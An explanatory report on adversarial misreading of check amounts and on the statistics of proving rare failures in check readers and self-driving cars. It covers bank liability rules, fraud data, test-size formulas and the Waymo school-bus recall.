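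The bank that accepts a deposit may cap how much a customer can deposit by phone in a day. A cap of $2,500, for example, would stop a $900 check that the software read as $9,000, but it wouldn't stop the $401 check that the software read as $701.

The bank may also hold the money before the depositor can withdraw it, which helps only if someone discovers the error during the hold. Federal rules limit the length of most holds but allow longer ones for large deposits, new accounts and checks the bank has reason to doubt.

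The bank on which the check is drawn, called the paying bank, can also catch the error. Many companies use a service called positive pay, in which they send their bank the number and amount of each check they issue. If the bank receives a request for $701 for a check the company listed at $401, it can ask the company before paying. Altered pixels can't defeat this comparison because the correct amount comes from the company's records, not the image. Checks written by individuals rarely have this protection.

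A clerk at either bank who looks at the image will see $401. But banks don't look at every check, and even large errors get through. In April 2000, a company that supplies convenience stores deposited a check for $240,000, and its bank entered the amount as $24,000. Wells Fargo, the paying bank, missed the error, and the company received $216,000 too little, according to BankersOnline.

If both banks miss the error, the customers have to catch it. The person who wrote the check can compare the $701 on the bank statement with the image of the check. A conventional forgery leaves no such mismatch, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* suggests that a thief may prefer forgery for that reason.

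Claims over wrongly entered amounts can come long after a thief has withdrawn the money. BankersOnline's *Time Limitation on Correcting Encoding Errors?* (2013) gives a general limit of three years under the Uniform Commercial Code and six months for corrections through the Federal Reserve.

Some consumers can get their money back while the bank investigates. Under Regulation CC, a Federal Reserve rule, a bank that hasn't settled a claim within ten business days must credit the customer with up to $2,500 of the loss. It must credit the rest by the 45th calendar day unless it has decided the claim by then. This right applies only if the bank charged the account for a substitute check, a paper copy that legally replaces the original, and gave the customer that copy. Customers who have seen only an image on a screen don't qualify.

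Some errors favor the bank. Reinhart's *Federal Regulators Issue Guidance Regarding "Deposit Reconciliation" Practices at Financial Institutions*, a law firm's summary of the 2016 guidance, gives the example of a customer who deposits $110 and receives credit for $100. If nobody corrects the error, the bank keeps the customer's $10. The CFPB (2016), the federal consumer finance regulator, said it expected banks to resolve such discrepancies and avoid harming consumers.

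### Who bears the loss

American law generally makes the bank whose software misread a check bear the cost. After reading a check, the bank that took the deposit encodes the amount, adding it in machine-readable form for other banks to use. Under section 4-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, whoever encodes a check guarantees to the banks that handle it later that the information is correct. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4-209* adds that if a customer encodes the check, as a business with its own scanner might, the customer's bank gives the same guarantee.

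In the $401 example, the paying bank sends $701 to the bank that took the deposit but may charge the person who wrote the check only $401. It can recover the $300 difference, plus expenses and lost interest, from the bank that encoded the wrong figure. That bank can try to recover the money from the depositor, but it bears the loss if the depositor has disappeared. According to an official comment in Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018), only the party that did the encoding breaches the guarantee, so banks that passed the check along aren't liable for the breach.

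Banks use this rule against each other. In an Alabama case published on FindLaw, a legal website, Troy Bank sought compensation from Citizens Bank for an encoding error. In the convenience-store case, the bank that had entered the wrong amount lost money.

A banker told BankersOnline of a claim that staff should now accept a check's numeric amount because machines read the checks. BankersOnline answered that the written words still prevail. A bank that encodes the digits bears the risk if the amount in words is different. Reading only the digits, as the 1998 check reader did, can save a bank money, but the bank then pays for any mismatch it misses.

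These guarantees originally covered paper checks. In a rule that took effect in July 2018, the Federal Reserve extended its own check warranties to electronically collected checks (Federal Register, 2017). The official interpretation in BankersOnline's *Sec. 229.34* confirms that the extended warranties include the one on encoding.

None of these texts mentions adversarial examples, but the encoding rule should apply to them. A person still reads $401 in the altered image, so $701 is the wrong encoding whatever caused the error. The table shows who usually bears the loss in this case and in more familiar ones if nobody can recover the money from the person responsible, although a customer's carelessness or late report can change the result.

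| What happened | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Software reads too high an amount, by accident or because of altered pixels | The bank that took the deposit |
| Software reads too low an amount | The depositor, until someone corrects the error |
| A forger raises the amount on the paper check | The bank that took the deposit |
| A forger prints a counterfeit check | The paying bank |

A bank that takes deposits has a financial reason to test its check reader for readings that are too high, since it will pay for most of them. It has less reason to look for readings that are too low, which may be why regulators issued guidance about them.

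### What a forger can already do

Check fraud is common. FinCEN, the part of the U.S. Treasury that collects reports of suspicious transactions, studied fraud involving checks stolen from the mail. Its *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* analyzes 15,417 reports that financial institutions filed over about six months in 2023. The reports involved more than $688 million, including failed attempts and some double counting. Thieves altered the stolen check in about 44% of cases, used it to make counterfeits in 26%, and signed it fraudulently in 20%.

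Thieves changed the name of the payee more often than the amount, and when they changed the amount, they usually raised it. They also preferred cash machines and remote deposit, which let them avoid tellers. None of FinCEN's categories involves fooling the software that reads the amount. However, a bank might record such an attack as an ordinary misreading, so the absence of these attacks from fraud reports is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

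More recent figures cover a wider range of fraud. In an Association for Financial Professionals survey with 465 responses, 76% of American organizations had experienced actual or attempted payments fraud in 2025 (Digital Transactions, *76% of U.S. Companies Were Subjected to Fraud in 2025*, 2026). The association says that fraud still affects checks more often than any other payment method, and that 72% of the organizations using checks plan to continue. *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions* (Pape, September 2026) reports on a federal indictment over thefts from nine institutions, including Bank of America.

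Compared with these methods, an attack on the amount reader would gain a thief little money. It raises the amount but leaves the payee unchanged, so it doesn't help with a stolen check made out to someone else. If an attacker gained $300 per success, as on the $401 check, and succeeded 17.1% of the time, the average gain would be about $51 per check if no later control caught the error. The median FinCEN report involved $14,215. A report can cover several checks and include failed attempts, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

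Balkanski and colleagues answer that check fraud cost American banks more than $1.3 billion in 2018, so even a modest new weakness could matter. An altered image may also be easier to explain away than a chemically washed check, because a few stray pixels look like dirt or a poor scan, and the depositor can blame the bank's software. Their argument would be stronger if someone found an easy attack that worked without access to the check-reading software.

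But such an attack would probably be harder to repeat than one on road signs, because the pixel changes in the 2020 experiment were specific to one check, while one sticker can fool many cars. A thief would also need an account to receive the money, and repeated deposits with similar errors would leave a record in that account.

Americans also write fewer checks each year. The Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* counts 9.2 billion check payments in 2024, down from 17.0 billion in 2015. The number fell by 5.9% a year between 2021 and 2024, and at that rate it would halve in about eleven years. PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Opens Door to Main Street’s Post-Check Payments Future* describes a Federal Reserve request for information that emphasizes the risks of leaving the check system as it is.

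The remaining checks are larger, however, averaging $2,653 in 2024, up from $945 in 2000. They totaled $24.45 trillion in 2024. Misreading the first digit of an average check changes the amount by at least $1,000, so one error can cost a bank more than it could when most checks were small.

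## How much testing shows that a serious misreading is rare

A carmaker and a bank both need to know how often their software will make a serious mistake. Testing can show, with a stated level of confidence, that the rate is below some limit, but it can't show that the rate is zero. At the same level of confidence, halving the limit doubles the number of trials required.

### The zero-failure rule

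If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

A tester needs about 3 million encounters without a miss to show that a car misses fewer than one stop sign per million encounters. A bank needs about 300,000 accepted checks without an error to show that a check reader accepts fewer than one wrong amount per 100,000 checks. If the reader rejects 17% of checks, as the 1998 system did, the bank has to feed it about 361,000 checks.

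The bank can afford its test, because having clerks read 300,000 checks at 10 cents each costs $30,000. If the clerks misread 1% of the amounts, the bank will also have to recheck about 3,000 disagreements. The car's test is harder. If a car passes one stop sign per mile, 100 test cars driving 200 miles a day would need about five months to pass enough signs. Someone must also compare the cars' records with a map or video to catch every miss.

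A system that barely meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it gets through 3/p trials without a failure 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit, 74% of the time. A plan that allows one failure passes more of the systems that are below the limit, but it takes about 4.7/p trials, or 4.7 million stop signs. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because someone who extends the test after each failure will pass too many bad systems.

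### Why video frames are not separate trials

A camera that records 20 frames per second takes about 60 frames as a car covers the last 40 meters to a sign at 30 mph, so 50,000 approaches produce 3 million frames. But the frames from one approach show the same sign in the same light, so the classifier tends to succeed or fail on them together. If the car detected the sign on all 50,000 approaches, the tester has shown a miss rate below about one in 17,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require treating every frame as an independent test.

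Statisticians estimate how many independent trials m related ones are worth with the formula

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 60 frames and r = 0.9, an approach is worth 1.1 independent trials. Repeated runs can have the same problem. In the parking-roof tests that Wang and colleagues ran on production cars, all three runs of every combination gave the same result, so 90 runs provided little more information than 30.

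Encounters in fleet data are less independent than they look, because the cars pass the same signs every day. Three million encounters might involve only 5,000 different signs. They are good evidence about those signs, but if misses depend mainly on the sign and its surroundings, they support only a claim of at most about one miss in 1,700 for new signs. Checks from one company, all printed by the same machine, are similarly repetitive.

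### Matching the test to the conditions of use

The zero-failure rule also assumes that the test inputs have the same mix of conditions as actual use. A car might miss one stop sign in 10,000 in low sun and none in other conditions. If low sun makes up 2% of driving, the overall rate is two misses per million, twice the limit.

If the tester drives mostly at midday and only 0.1% of the 3 million encounters are in low sun, the test includes 3,000 difficult cases and the car has a 74% chance of passing. With the right mix, the test includes 60,000 difficult cases and the chance falls to about 0.25%.

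A bank can avoid this problem by drawing its test checks at random from recent deposits. A carmaker can sample this way only from roads where its cars already drive, so it has to estimate the mix of images for a new city.

### Driving to safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied the zero-failure rule to whole cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

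Real cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions: how far the cars must drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20%, and how far they must drive to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Miles with no failure | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
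|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion figure comes from the number of deaths the tester must observe. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing a 5% improvement on the human rate would take 215 billion miles.

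Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods. They considered their figures optimistic because they treated the human rate as exactly known, although many crashes go unreported and human driving changes from year to year.

Testers can reduce the test distance by measuring an event more frequent than a death. For example, they could count missed stop signs, since most cause no crash. But they would still have to estimate how often a miss leads to an injury.

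### Simulation, chosen scenarios and prior evidence

Simulation lets developers test rare situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but human crashes don't include the new kinds of mistakes that software might make.

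Scenario sampling means testing difficult situations more often than they occur and then correcting for their true frequency. If one stop sign in 1,000 is partly hidden by a branch, a tester might run 10,000 such cases. Ten misses would give a rate of 1 in 1,000 for hidden signs, which adds

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 miss per million encounters

to the overall rate. Random driving would need about 10 million encounters to include as many hidden signs. The saving depends on knowing how common hidden signs are. It also depends on having other grounds to believe that the car almost never misses a visible sign, because checking that by random testing would again take millions of encounters.

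Another reply to Kalra and Paddock is that developers don't start from complete ignorance. A researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues made this argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. The researcher argued that nobody would build a self-driving vehicle without taking many precautions first, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence that developers already had.

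Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Say that design reviews and track tests justify 90% confidence that a car misses one sign in 10 million, and that the remaining 10% is the chance of a hidden flaw that makes it miss one in 100,000. The car then meets 300,000 signs without a miss. A sound car would do this 97% of the time and a flawed one only 5% of the time, so confidence in the car rises to

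(0.9 × 0.97) / (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99.4%

This takes a tenth of the trials that the zero-failure rule requires, but the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If half of the initial doubt concerns a smaller flaw that causes two misses per million, the same 300,000 encounters raise confidence to only 96.7%, because a car with the smaller flaw would usually pass too. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely still needs about 3/p trials. The Bayesian argument therefore relies less on the road test and much more on earlier evidence, which a reviewer has to judge.

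### What robotaxi fleets have shown

Robotaxis have since driven distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo gives a total of 271.3 million through June 2026, an increase of about 100 million miles in six months.

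Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It reports that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because three is a small count, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

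Deaths alone are still too rare to compare. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, even though its mileage nearly equals the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case. That case assumes no deaths and uses a national average, while Waymo's cars drive in a few cities.

Intersection crashes are the most relevant to stop signs. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. If Waymo's cars often ran stop signs, its count would probably be higher. But the count also depends on how the cars handle traffic lights and other drivers' mistakes, and a car can run many stop signs without hitting anyone.

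Other methods give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates, so it needs no mileage figures and can include every company that reports to the federal government. Its results also point to fewer intersection crashes.

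Waymo produced most of this evidence, although outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. Analysts object that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and the cities where Waymo operates get little snow. The results therefore provide little evidence about a privately owned car that relies on its camera on an unmapped road.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before its record alone showed that it was safer. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about four weeks, but by then the version is already carrying passengers.

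### Combining attack tests with failure rates

An attack that exposes a failure doesn't show how often the failure will occur, because the tester searched for the input instead of drawing it at random. If a sticker makes a classifier miss a stop sign, cars might encounter a similar sign every week or never.

If f is the miss rate on ordinary signs, a the miss rate on attacked signs, and q the share of signs that someone has attacked, the overall miss rate is

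(1 − q)f + qa

Random testing estimates f, and attack testing gives some idea of a. Neither measures q, which depends on people's motives and has to come from police reports, road inspections or monitoring of cars in service. If f is one in a million and a is 6.67% (the share of combinations that succeeded in the tests on production cars), attacks cause as many misses as ordinary driving when about one sign in 67,000 carries an attack. If the attack is a sticker that always works, one sign in a million is enough to cause that many misses.

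Average error rates also don't show how attacks cluster. If a fleet passes one altered sign 200 times a day for a month and misses it every time, the 6,000 misses equal the number expected in 6 billion encounters at the target rate. Besides a low average, a carmaker therefore needs a way to detect repeated failures at one place and correct them within hours.

Attack tests can also guide a search for natural failures. If an attack shows that a dark band across the lower half of a sign makes the detector miss it, engineers can check a random sample of fleet video to estimate how often shadows of that shape fall on signs. If one sign in 50,000 has such a shadow and the car misses half of those signs, this flaw alone causes one miss in 100,000 encounters, ten times the limit.

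### Letting the cost of an error set the threshold

The limits of one in a million and one in 100,000 are round numbers, and a better requirement would start from the cost of an error. For a bank, this gives the threshold described earlier, 1 − c/m. If a clerk's review (c) costs 10 cents and an average misreading (m) costs $50, the threshold is 99.8%. The table uses invented results to show how four thresholds might perform on 100,000 checks.

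| Confidence threshold | Sent to a clerk | Misread and accepted | Clerks' cost | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 400 | $500 | $20,000 | $20,500 |
| 99% | 15,000 | 60 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| 99.8% | 30,000 | 12 | $3,000 | $600 | $3,600 |
| 99.98% | 60,000 | 2 | $6,000 | $100 | $6,100 |

The 99.8% threshold is the cheapest, as the formula predicts. Raising it to 99.98% would send another 30,000 checks to clerks and cost $3,000, while preventing ten errors worth $500 in total. At 99.8%, the bank still accepts 12 wrong amounts among 70,000 checks, or about 17 per 100,000. A rule that allowed only one per 100,000 would cost this bank far more than it saved.

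The threshold should also rise with the amount at stake. If each error costs $5 to investigate and the bank never recovers a fifth of the money, a $20 error costs $9 and requires a threshold of 98.9%, while a $10,000 error costs $2,005 and requires 99.995%. Confirming that the software is right that often would take about 60,000 large checks without an error, so a bank with fewer should send every large check to a clerk. The software should judge a check's size by the largest plausible reading, not just the most likely one, or it will treat a $240,000 check that it reads as $24,000 as a smaller risk.

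A car can't refer a doubtful reading to a clerk, so it must either slow down or drive on. If b is the harm from slowing for nothing and m the harm from running a stop sign, the car should slow when the probability of a stop sign exceeds b/(b + m). If running the sign is 1,000 times as harmful, that threshold is about 0.1%. A car should therefore begin to slow on a slight suspicion, whereas a bank should accept a reading only when it is nearly certain. The car's threshold can't be too low, however, because needless braking also causes crashes.

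### The Waymo school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how an update can invalidate earlier evidence. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2,000 Waymo vehicles after a media report about a robotaxi that, according to Claims Journal (2025), had stopped beside such a bus and then driven on.

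Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behavior and no collisions.

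On this account, the cars had begun to yield to the bus, so recognition was not at fault. A test of the classifier on pictures of stop arms would probably have given the same score before and after the August update. Only a test of the whole car, with a bus that stayed stopped long enough, would have exposed the change.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. The company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

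NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case that involved a human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students, and its software sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause. The query suggests that the software had not identified the signals with confidence, so recognition may have played a part, but the wrong answer came from a person, and a test of the software alone would have missed that error.

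NHTSA opened its recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Claims Journal reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The counts are hard to interpret because Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already mentioned 19 Austin incidents in an email to Waymo before the recall. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have worked, but police don't cite every violation.

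A fleet can have very few serious crashes and still mishandle uncommon instructions from people and signs. None of Waymo's 12 cited violations caused a collision, so its crash statistics showed little sign of the problem. The company has also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

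Field data is also a slow way to check a fix. The 12 citations came over 50 days, or about one every four days. By the zero-failure rule, a developer would need about 125 days without a citation to show that the fix had cut this rate by 90%, assuming the same amount of driving near school buses. A developer that releases new software every few weeks would have replaced the fixed version before then.

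Before each release, developers therefore need to retest more than the part they changed. The August update altered predictions about other road users, but the failure appeared at school buses. A basic safeguard is to keep every known failure as a test and run all of these tests on each new version, with remote workers included where the car relies on them. These tests cover only known failures, so developers also need new random cases. They can reuse statistical evidence from an older version only if they can show that the update doesn't affect the behavior in question.
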